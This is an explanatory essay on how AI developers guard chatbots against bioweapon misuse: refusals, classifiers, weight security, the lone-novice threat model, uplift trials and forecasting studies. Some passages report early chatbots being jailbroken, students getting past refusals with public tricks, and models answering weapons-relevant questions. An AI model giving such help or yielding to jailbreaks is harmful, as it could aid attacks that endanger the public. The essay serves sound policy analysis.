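# AI Safeguards Against Bioweapons and the Lone-Novice Threat Model: Refusals, Classifiers and Restricted Weights

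## The safeguards and the lone novice they were built for

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that develop them add safeguards to keep people from using the models to make biological weapons, which are bacteria, viruses or toxins released to cause disease or death. The companies designed these safeguards largely around the lone novice, meaning one person or a very small group with no organisation or state behind them, at most basic scientific training, and no practical experience of the work in question. The worry is that a chatbot could give such a person help that once only a specialist could give.

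### Refusals, classifiers and closed weights

The simplest safeguard is the refusal, in which a developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky biological work, according to *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Someone who rewords a refused request may get a different result, and testers call a prompt that gets round the safeguards a jailbreak.

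A classifier is a separate AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and can block them. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, runs one set of classifiers while the user waits and a more powerful set afterwards, when speed no longer matters, to look for jailbreaks the first set missed. Classifiers act on a conversation or on the traffic of a whole account. OpenAI can suspend an account that its monitoring flags and, in extreme cases, contact the police.

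Refusals and classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without classifiers. Outsiders can get a copy if the developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weights model, or if someone steals them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls against theft. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to move such large files. The controls mainly target "sophisticated non-state actors". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists similar controls, including a program on the risk from the company's own staff.

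A refusal applies to a request, a classifier to a conversation, and weight security to a copy of the model. These safeguards only limit use of the model they protect. They can't secure a laboratory freezer, block an order for synthetic DNA, or restrict a military institute that runs its own AI system.

### Threat models, uplift and dual-use research

To decide what a model should refuse, a developer needs a threat model, which is a stated assumption about who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. When Anthropic began testing its models for biological risk, it first worked with specialists to define which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to matter. Anthropic noted in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that a single alarming answer is often not enough to cause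 harm, which tends to require combining many correct pieces of information.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published two years later, shows how far such an assumption shapes the engineering. It concerns models that might significantly help people "with basic STEM backgrounds", the capability threshold at which the company applies stronger protection. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A person who needs that much guidance gains little from one lucky answer, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that defeat the safeguards across a whole subject, and did not try to block every isolated fact that a user could look up elsewhere. It acknowledged that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough. This approach is sensible against a novice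 but looks much less adequate against an attacker who already knows most of the work.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other sources. OpenAI made this a design principle of its testing, and *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes it as "improvement over existing resources". The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats a textbook may sound frightening but add nothing. Anthropic's trials compare people who have Claude and the internet with people who have only the internet. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. An explanation that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be useless to a virologist, who may be stuck on a problem a beginner would never reach. A trial on novices therefore doesn't measure uplift for specialists.

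Dual-use research, whose results can serve both medicine and weapons, also poses a problem. A vaccine developer and an attacker may ask a chatbot the same question in the same words. The model has only what they write, and any purpose they state may be false. Every safeguard that works on text has this problem, and the usual way around it is to vet the user. Anthropic, for example, exempts some organisations from its live classifiers after manually checking that they are legitimate and handle information securely.

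### Four sources of a catastrophe

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes with approval the 2018 US biodefence strategy's description of threats as "naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate in origin". Apart from natural outbreaks, a biological catastrophe could come from four sources, which differ in what the people involved already have.

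The novice may have the intent but lacks the skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. An insider is a trained person with legitimate access to a laboratory, dangerous materials or a restricted AI model. The main protection against insiders is that very few of them want to do harm. A state program is a weapons effort that a government runs or sponsors, openly or in secret. It has people and money. CSIS puts the American program of the Second World War at around 4,500 staff and 60 million dollars, and the Japanese one at roughly 3,000 staff. An unintended release is the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory or production site, and it can happen without anyone having misused a chatbot.

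Real cases do not always fit one of these groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed several times in the 1990s to use biological weapons, had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, far more than a lone actor and far less than a state. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician whom they accused of trying to obtain the toxin ricin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a lead investigator told reporters that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had asked for information already available online. As a physician, he had years of scientific training, though not in weapons, and seems to have been neither a novice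 nor an insider.

The historical record is little help in ranking the four by how much AI changes them. The New York Times counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, including the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans. Most experts it consulted think a major catastrophe remains unlikely.

### How the novice entered AI policy in 2023

American policymakers became aware of the risk that AI could help a lone novice build a bioweapon between April and July 2023, through a White House briefing, a classroom exercise and a Senate hearing. These events explain why companies chose this threat model. They cannot establish how much current models help a novice, because they concerned models such as GPT-4 and the Claude of early 2023, which are several generations behind those of late 2026.

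*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper published that June, contrasted a status quo in which few actors can cause large-scale harm with a world in which language models make existing capabilities available to more people. In April of that year, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a black box a little larger than a Rubik's Cube to the office building next to the West Wing. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and he told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Casagrande called the box a stunt, Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024) reports.

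Accounts differ on where the box came from. Bloomberg reported that Casagrande prepared it after his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had tested Claude under contract to Anthropic, with staff playing the part of a bioterrorist. The New York Times, describing what appears to be the same event, reported that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the questions to ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and a colleague carried them in. In both accounts, the contents were unassembled and a professional had used a chatbot's answers to put the box together. The box showed that an expert could get correct answers and buy the ingredients, but it was an inference that a beginner could do the same and then do the laboratory work.

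Casagrande (2023) described the testing behind the briefing to a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His testers held advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. They wrote several dozen questions on the knowledge an attacker would need at each stage and put each one to the models at least ten times, because a language model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. The team also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. Those versions did significantly worse, so Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer errors.

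He acknowledged that red-teaming, in which testers probe a system for weaknesses, could not establish whether the answers were enough to enable anyone to carry out an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well. A first small comparison had given mixed results, and nobody had yet run a large one. His findings applied to experts as well as novices. The models could help people with less training, he wrote, and they could also help an experienced scientist with the parts of an attack that no scientific education covers.

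The MIT exercise is the only one of the three in which novices used the chatbots themselves. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one hour in a course called "Safeguarding the Future". Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and those with graduate training in the sciences abstained. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and tried to learn from them how to obtain an agent that could cause a pandemic. By the end, the chatbots had named four pathogens that experts already regard as pandemic candidates and had pointed the groups to published methods and suppliers. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with tricks already public on the internet, while the third met no refusals.

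The exercise showed that the refusals of early 2023 were weak, and that people without a biology background could quickly collect information that a specialist would recognise as relevant. It did not measure how much the chatbots added, because the students could also use search engines on their own devices and no group worked with the internet alone. No one attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues call it "a qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated prompts, and the findings rest on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk, so they were better prepared than most novices.

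The conclusions went much further. In their abstract, Soice and colleagues suggest that once scientists credibly identify an agent capable of causing a pandemic, chatbots will put it within reach of many people, including some who have barely worked in a laboratory or never have. They also write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attribute this mainly to how little the public knows about which agents would work, rather than to any limit in the chatbots. But an hour of questions and answers could not test whether a beginner would succeed in the lab, and the forecast depends on that step.

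On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) drew on six months of work with biosecurity experts. Anthropic had hired Casagrande's firm for the same collaboration, so the hearing and the briefing were not independent pieces of evidence. The collaborators studied whether AI systems could supply steps in weapons production that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and found that they could supply some, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. In its own account of the study, published the next day, Anthropic described the advantage over internet access as probably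 small at the time but growing relatively fast.

In his prepared text, he warned of a wider "range of actors" with the technical capability for a large attack, without mentioning novices. At the hearing, he spoke of "enabling many more actors", according to the record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported this as help for "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors". That reading is natural but narrower than what he said, because the wider range also includes a trained biologist who lacks one specialised skill.

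Amodei's testimony already outlined today's safeguards. Anthropic had trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biological requests and had built systems to detect users who broke its rules. He urged strict security for the weights and warned that bad actors might steal a model, build their own, or adapt an open one.

The idea spread quickly. By November, Vice President Kamala Harris was warning of "AI-formulated bioweapons", President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI with provisions on dangerous biological materials, and the danger had become a standard argument against releasing model weights, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). The Jerusalem Post reports that the Trump administration has since revoked the order. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had interviewed former American and Soviet weapons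 scientists, was already doubtful. She told Semafor that each stage of bioweapons work needs different, highly trained people, and that an AI model cannot replace what they learned in the laboratory.

### Safeguards fitted to one kind of person

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic explains that its evaluations currently focus on non-experts but grants that this is "far from the only scenario". Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that the field has fixated on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

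Safeguards designed for a lone novice may do little to stop insiders, governments or accidents. An insider may need only one answer from a model, rather than the months of tutoring a novice needs, and may have an account that the live classifiers do not cover. A government can hire experts rather than rely on a chatbot for their knowledge, and it can run its own model. An accident may happen without any malicious request that a model could refuse.

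Yet the safeguards can sometimes catch people they weren't designed for. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described possible weapons-related work it had blocked, including that of a scientist who wanted to make a virus more harmful. The company could tell that the work was intended for a military research institute, but not whether it was meant for a weapon.

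## The case for guarding against novices first

The developers' case for putting novices first starts from an explanation of why biological attacks have been rare. Amodei gives the fullest version of it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He had been warning about AI and bioweapons for years (Fortune, 2026), and the essay adds an argument about the kind of person who would carry out such an attack.

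### Motive and ability

Amodei starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's idea that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. He argues that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and the discipline. Amodei fears that an AI model could walk a person of average ability through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help a customer fix a computer. A loner with the motive would then also have a virologist's ability.

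Amodei concedes that there are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have sent the 2001 anthrax letters, was a biodefence researcher. Seiichi Endo, who worked on Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Amodei also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict him. He replies that only capable people can succeed at a very difficult attack, however many less capable people would like to. If such attacks became easier, he expects that more of the less capable would try, as they already do with school shootings.

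That reply is reasonable, but it means that past attacks can't show whether skilled people are less likely to want mass death. If only experts can succeed, the successful attackers will be experts whether or not expertise and malice tend to go together. The claim that skilled people are less likely to want mass death therefore rests mostly on plausible assumptions about how a scientific career changes people and what kind of people it selects for.

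The argument also depends on the number of potential attackers. In a footnote, Amodei explains that he worries about large actors when the danger is a seizure of power, because an actor must overcome everyone else to seize it, so the strongest matter most. He worries about small actors when the danger is destruction. Where attack is much easier than defence, even weak actors can do enormous damage, and defenders have to worry about "the most numerous threats", which are likely to be small. The motive to cause such damage may be extremely rare, but he thinks that across millions of people and several years someone will probably have it.

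Amodei says that states worry him too and discusses them in a separate chapter on seizing power. His list of abuses there covers autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy, but not biological weapons. He explains why novices might become dangerous but doesn't compare that danger with what a government's weapons scientists could do with the same model.

### Where a model makes the most difference

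Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal threat model. It covers "individuals or small groups with limited resources" who use AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons that already exist. Anthropic is concerned that a capable AI model could offer far more help than the public internet and so "raise novices to the level of experts". The company developed the threat model with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

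Anthropic used similar reasoning to decide which weapons to prioritize. It left radiological and nuclear weapons out of this analysis because attackers are held back more by access to materials than by lack of knowledge. It ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because a chemical attacker, unlike one with a contagious pathogen, would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the police could detect them before they reached that scale. The company therefore prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because lack of knowledge and skill is a large part of what holds attackers back and AI could supply some of both.

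Guarding against novices first means ranking threats by how much AI changes them rather than by how dangerous they are. A state program may be able to do far more harm than any novice, but it ranks lower because it can already hire experts. This ranking makes sense for a company deciding what its own product should refuse. A government deciding how to spend its biosecurity budget would also need to rank threats by danger.

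The developers also argue that nobody can undo a pandemic once it has begun. Amodei writes that pathogens spread on their own, while defence requires people to very quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. He supports early-warning systems, air purification and faster vaccines, but he expects them to be of limited use for now and concludes that prevention has to be the main defence. To show the scale of the harm, Anthropic cites research estimating that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and 13.8 trillion dollars of lost output.

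However, the damage from a pandemic does not depend on whether the pathogen escaped from a laboratory or a terrorist released it. The point about recall is therefore a strong reason to prevent pandemics from every source. Only the arguments about numbers and missing knowledge are reasons to start with novices.

### The objections Amodei answers

According to Amodei, sceptics said in 2023 that everything a chatbot could tell an attacker was already on Google. He replies, much as he did in his Senate testimony, that some steps were never on Google and that models were beginning to supply them. Sceptics then objected that models offered theory but weren't useful from beginning to end. He answers that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

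In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic compared written plans for acquiring a weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but every participant still made critical errors. A better plan may raise the chance of success, though the scores don't show by how much, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such results how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

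Others object that society could stop attackers by other means, above all by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are buying. Amodei agrees that governments should require this. When he wrote, the United States had no such federal requirement, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order for a dangerous sequence. He thinks such checks should supplement safeguards on AI models rather than replace them.

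The objection Amodei respects most is that bad actors may not want to use biological weapons even if they can. The attacker might catch the disease, it is hard to target particular victims, and a slow laboratory project doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. The work also takes months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for it. Amodei calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection" because motives can change, and ideologically driven terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to spend a great deal of time and effort on an attack.

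His answer changes the likely attacker from an impulsive loner to a patient, ideologically committed plotter. In designing its safeguards, Anthropic likewise assumes a novice who keeps asking for help over weeks or months. These safeguards therefore best fit an attacker with little training but unusual persistence. Such people exist, but there must be far fewer of them than angry people with internet access, so the argument from numbers is weaker than it first appears.

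Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in a single session and then work without further help. It rates the catastrophic risk from its models under this threat model as "very low but not negligible". It gives the same rating to a world in which every developer had similar models and practices, so that rating does not cover developers without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rates the risk of better-resourced, expert-backed teams making novel weapons slightly higher, as low but with substantial uncertainty.

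### How the companies word their thresholds

Developers commit to stronger safeguards through capability thresholds, and the wording of a threshold determines whose needs the testers measure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025), a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It defines the risk as more frequent terrorism by "non-state actors", which leaves out governments.

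OpenAI's Critical level covers help to experts rather than novices. A model reaches it if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", meaning a new agent about as dangerous as those on the US government's most serious list. A model also reaches it if it can produce a dangerous agent without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model to the public. For a Critical model, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

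Anthropic's threshold for its stronger protections, which concerns people with basic STEM backgrounds, is close to OpenAI's High level. Neither company's wording describes a complete beginner. Amodei's essay refers both to "someone of average knowledge and ability" and to a person with a science degree outside biology, who are quite different people to protect against. OpenAI's word "relevant" could even include someone with some training in biology. A safeguard that works against a science graduate should also work against a layperson, but a trial that finds a model helpful to graduates doesn't show that it would help anyone else.

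The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a new model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what last year's chatbots offered. In its threat model, Anthropic uses the current public internet as the baseline. Under OpenAI's fixed baseline, a dangerous capability still counts after many companies offer it. Anthropic's baseline shows more clearly what one more source of help would change.

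OpenAI's levels also leave a gap. High covers a novice and a known threat, and Critical covers an expert and a novel one. Neither directly describes a trained person who uses a model to help make a known agent. OpenAI has not overlooked such people, since it has written elsewhere that the same abilities could "assist highly skilled actors in creating bioweapons". The gap seems to follow from how the company chooses which dangers to track. Among other conditions, a danger must be "net new", meaning that the people involved could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The danger from a novice meets this condition, but the danger from an expert who could already make a known agent almost by definition does not.

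This wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so in any field, including biology.

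Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as any in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. Its focus on novices did not come from a legal definition. Amodei describes SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws and notes that they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. When he wrote his essay, nothing required companies to keep their classifiers. Classifiers made up nearly 5% of the cost of running some Claude models, and he worried that competitors would drop theirs to save money. He wanted transparency rules first but thought it might soon be time for legislation aimed specifically at bioweapons.

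### Turning test results into a risk estimate

Even a model that clearly helps novices might add little danger if hardly anyone would use it for an attack. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, tried to connect help for novices to added danger in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He examined what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

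Righetti's definition of lone wolves includes people with doctorates as well as novices, and he names Ivins as an example. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. The developers reason the same way. Righetti writes that anthrax and state misuse need separate analysis, and that his estimates are better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

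Righetti identifies three obstacles. An attacker must know which pathogen could cause an epidemic, have the laboratory skill to make it, and obtain materials and work for months without anyone noticing. Experts told him that no single obstacle stops every attempt, and compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer has holes but few holes line up. Help with several obstacles at once can therefore raise the risk by more than the sum of the separate effects.

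The model has six parameters:

- **A**, the number of people of a given type
- **L**, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- **O**, the share whom someone would still catch or stop
- **R**, the share who would try in a given year
- **E**, the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic
- **D**, the number of deaths if it does

Righetti considers three types of people: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each type, he in effect multiplies A × L × (1 − O) × R to estimate the number of capable attempts in a year. Adding up these estimates and multiplying by E gives the annual probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that by D gives the expected deaths. Because he gives the parameters ranges and runs simulations over them, the published results don't exactly equal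 the product of his central values.

In the model, a test result changes L. Righetti supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. This raises the share of capable graduates from about 1% to 11%. He also raises the figures for the other two types, and he assumes that graduates and laypeople become twice as likely to try. Together, these changes raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages, since nearly every year would have no deaths and a very rare year might have 2.5 million.

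With Righetti's central values, roughly 70% of the added risk comes from science graduates and about a fifth from people without a science degree. Laboratory biologists, who begin with far more skill, contribute a tenth or less. Within the model, the developers are right that AI changes the danger mostly by adding to the number of capable people. But this result follows largely from Righetti's assumption that AI increases graduates' capability elevenfold and biologists' only twofold.

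The weakest parameter is R, because a laboratory trial can improve the estimate of how many people could make a virus but not of how many would want to. Righetti puts the figure for graduates at about 0.03 per million per year, rising to 0.06 with AI. Such estimates have to come from a handful of historical cases, comparisons with other crimes and expert judgment. If the true figure were ten times lower, the risk from graduates would be too. His 90% range for the annual probability with AI runs from 0.15%, which is his central estimate without AI, to 13%.

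Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat lower than his. Their figures are useful support, but because they were reviewing his work, they may have started from his numbers.

Anthropic cites Righetti's report as preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks. The report supports that claim, with the uncertainty he describes, but it can't justify ranking novices above governments because its model doesn't include governments.

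### How much experts think safeguards would help

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how thirteen possible advances in AI would change it.

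The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute and SecureBio then ran that comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also gives a forecast of 0.4% with safeguards in place. On these forecasts, AI would raise the risk by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and safeguards would lower it by 1.1 points, removing roughly 92% of the added risk.

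That calculation mixes two scenarios, though. Experts gave the 0.4% figure on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their forecast for that scenario without safeguards was 1.25%, so AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards remove 0.85, or about 89% of that increase. The correction is small, and on either calculation the remaining risk is a third higher than the baseline. Both calculations also subtract one group median from another, which doesn't necessarily give the reduction that a typical expert expected.

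The experts imagined three safeguards together: governments required the most advanced models to keep their weights closed, companies protected those models against jailbreaks, and major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. The 89% figure applies to the combination, so it can't be credited to refusals and classifiers alone. Screening would also work against attackers who never used a chatbot, so it could lower the risk from trained people as well as from novices. Screening was still not a federal requirement in the United States when Amodei wrote his essay a year later.

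The forecasters' later record gives reasons for caution. Parry, Williams and colleagues at the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%.

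The 2025 forecasters underestimated how soon models would score highly on a virology test, and the later group overestimated how much models would help beginners in practice. Both errors bear on the case for guarding against novices, which assumes that a more knowledgeable model makes its users more capable. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more, but the two errors together suggest that experts had treated test scores as a better guide to practical skill than they were.

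Forecasters also disagree about the underlying danger. In the later survey, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. Williams found in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally rated catastrophic biological risks as less likely than specialists did. There are few past events against which to test such estimates. Righetti notes that experts in a 2005 survey put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, and that checking predictions of such rare events against the past does little to improve them.

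After learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters evidently think that novices' skill matters, but they do not expect the risk to rise in proportion to it. One likely reason is that the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which can happen regardless of what novices know.

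## Two opposing cases: the wrong attackers, and an overstated danger

The focus on novices draws two opposing criticisms. Some critics accept that AI makes biological attacks more likely but think the safeguards target the wrong people, and want them extended to cover states, organised groups and trained scientists. Others doubt that a chatbot could make a novice dangerous, and would rather put money and effort into natural pandemics, laboratory security or ordinary intelligence work.

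### Watching the wrong people

Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. Cassidy Nelson directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Both agree with the AI companies that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen, and they are glad the companies test for this risk. But they object that the focus on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" has drawn attention away from other attackers and weapons. Making sarin, an improvised explosive or a non-contagious biological agent involves different steps from making a contagious virus, so a test designed around viruses reveals little about how much a model would help with the others.

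These weapons would kill fewer people than a pandemic, but Hersman and Nelson think attacks with them are more likely. They also worry about missed warnings, since a person who asks a model about explosives today may be practising for a biological attack later. They want separate tests for each kind of weapon. They propose partnerships in which security-cleared staff combine what intelligence agencies know about hostile states and groups with what companies know about suspicious users.

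The companies do pay some attention to skilled attackers. Anthropic has a separate threat model for expert-backed teams, and OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts. Hersman and Nelson are right that testing has concentrated on novices, but their article gives no evidence of how much a model would help a government or an organised group. The developers give states lower priority because states can already hire experts, and challenging that reasoning would require evidence that AI helps experts too.

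Denmark's biosecurity authority, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness (CBB), licenses the possession of dangerous biological material and can respond to an incident at any hour, according to Statens Serum Institut's *Centre for Biosecurity & Biopreparedness*. In June 2026 it updated the national assessment of man-made biological threats for the first time since 2020. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a blog post by Sørensen about the assessment, reports that CBB sees AI giving only a limited advantage to people without a professional background but a significant one to competent people, above all in developing new weapons.

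According to Sørensen, CBB reasons that because chatbots make mistakes, someone who already knows the subject has to check their answers. CBB therefore expects it to be a while before chatbots are much use to people without training and hands-on experience. Trained people can check the answers, and they can also use specialised AI tools that predict the effect of a genetic change or propose new proteins.

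CBB's evidence on novices is old. It cites the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT and a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing attackers produced equally viable plans with and without a language model. It bases its judgment about experts on what the tools can do in research, and nobody has run a trial that settles which group gains more. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), a magazine article, notes that the field still lacks good data on this. It does report Anthropic's finding that PhD-level experts worked much faster and wrote better laboratory protocols with recent Claude models than with the internet alone. Every protocol still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

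AI design tools offer more direct evidence that experts can benefit. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, told 80,000 Hours that scientists had used an AI model to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the resulting viruses worked better than the best ones already known. Skilled people built and tested them, so the result shows what a trained team can gain but not whether beginners would benefit. The viruses were also harmless to people. The German parliament's technology assessment office considers it unclear whether AI could deliberately improve complex traits of dangerous pathogens, such as how easily they spread (TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*).

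Sørensen says the safeguards focus on novices because novices are easy to test. A company can give a model to people without a scientific background and check whether they get further than they would with a search engine. A trained scientist is much harder to test for and to stop, because they ask the same routine questions as thousands of legitimate researchers and never mention a purpose. This complaint is Sørensen's own, but CBB approves of the companies' capability thresholds. She would prefer controls more like those on physical laboratories, which involve licences and repeated checks as the work continues. Danish law already requires researchers who develop certain dual-use techniques to ask the authority whether they need a licence.

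However, some skilled users do get caught. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic has reported five cases of people who hid which country they were in and sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. People with some training seem more likely than beginners to make such requests. The cases show that a company can detect some of these requests, but not how many it misses.

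### Why instructions may not be enough

The best-known sceptical argument about novices concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programs, thinks the main obstacle to a biological weapon is knowledge, according to a summary by her university, George Mason University (2024). Anthropic agrees that knowledge is the main obstacle, but the two disagree about whether a chatbot can supply the kind that matters.

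Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that scientists learn much of their craft from one another, and that even someone who thoroughly understands a biological agent's civilian uses can't easily turn that knowledge into a weapon. New technology doesn't remove this difficulty, because it creates problems that take new expertise to solve. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the muscle memory and sense memory used in delicate laboratory work as examples of what people learn from a mentor and can't learn by reading. Living material also reacts to small differences in temperature, water and contamination, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another until someone with experience adjusts it.

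A person who needs a chatbot's help also won't know when its advice is bad, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, said in the same article that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models often encouraged unworkable ideas proposed by experts. Unlike an expert, a novice has very little chance of noticing such errors.

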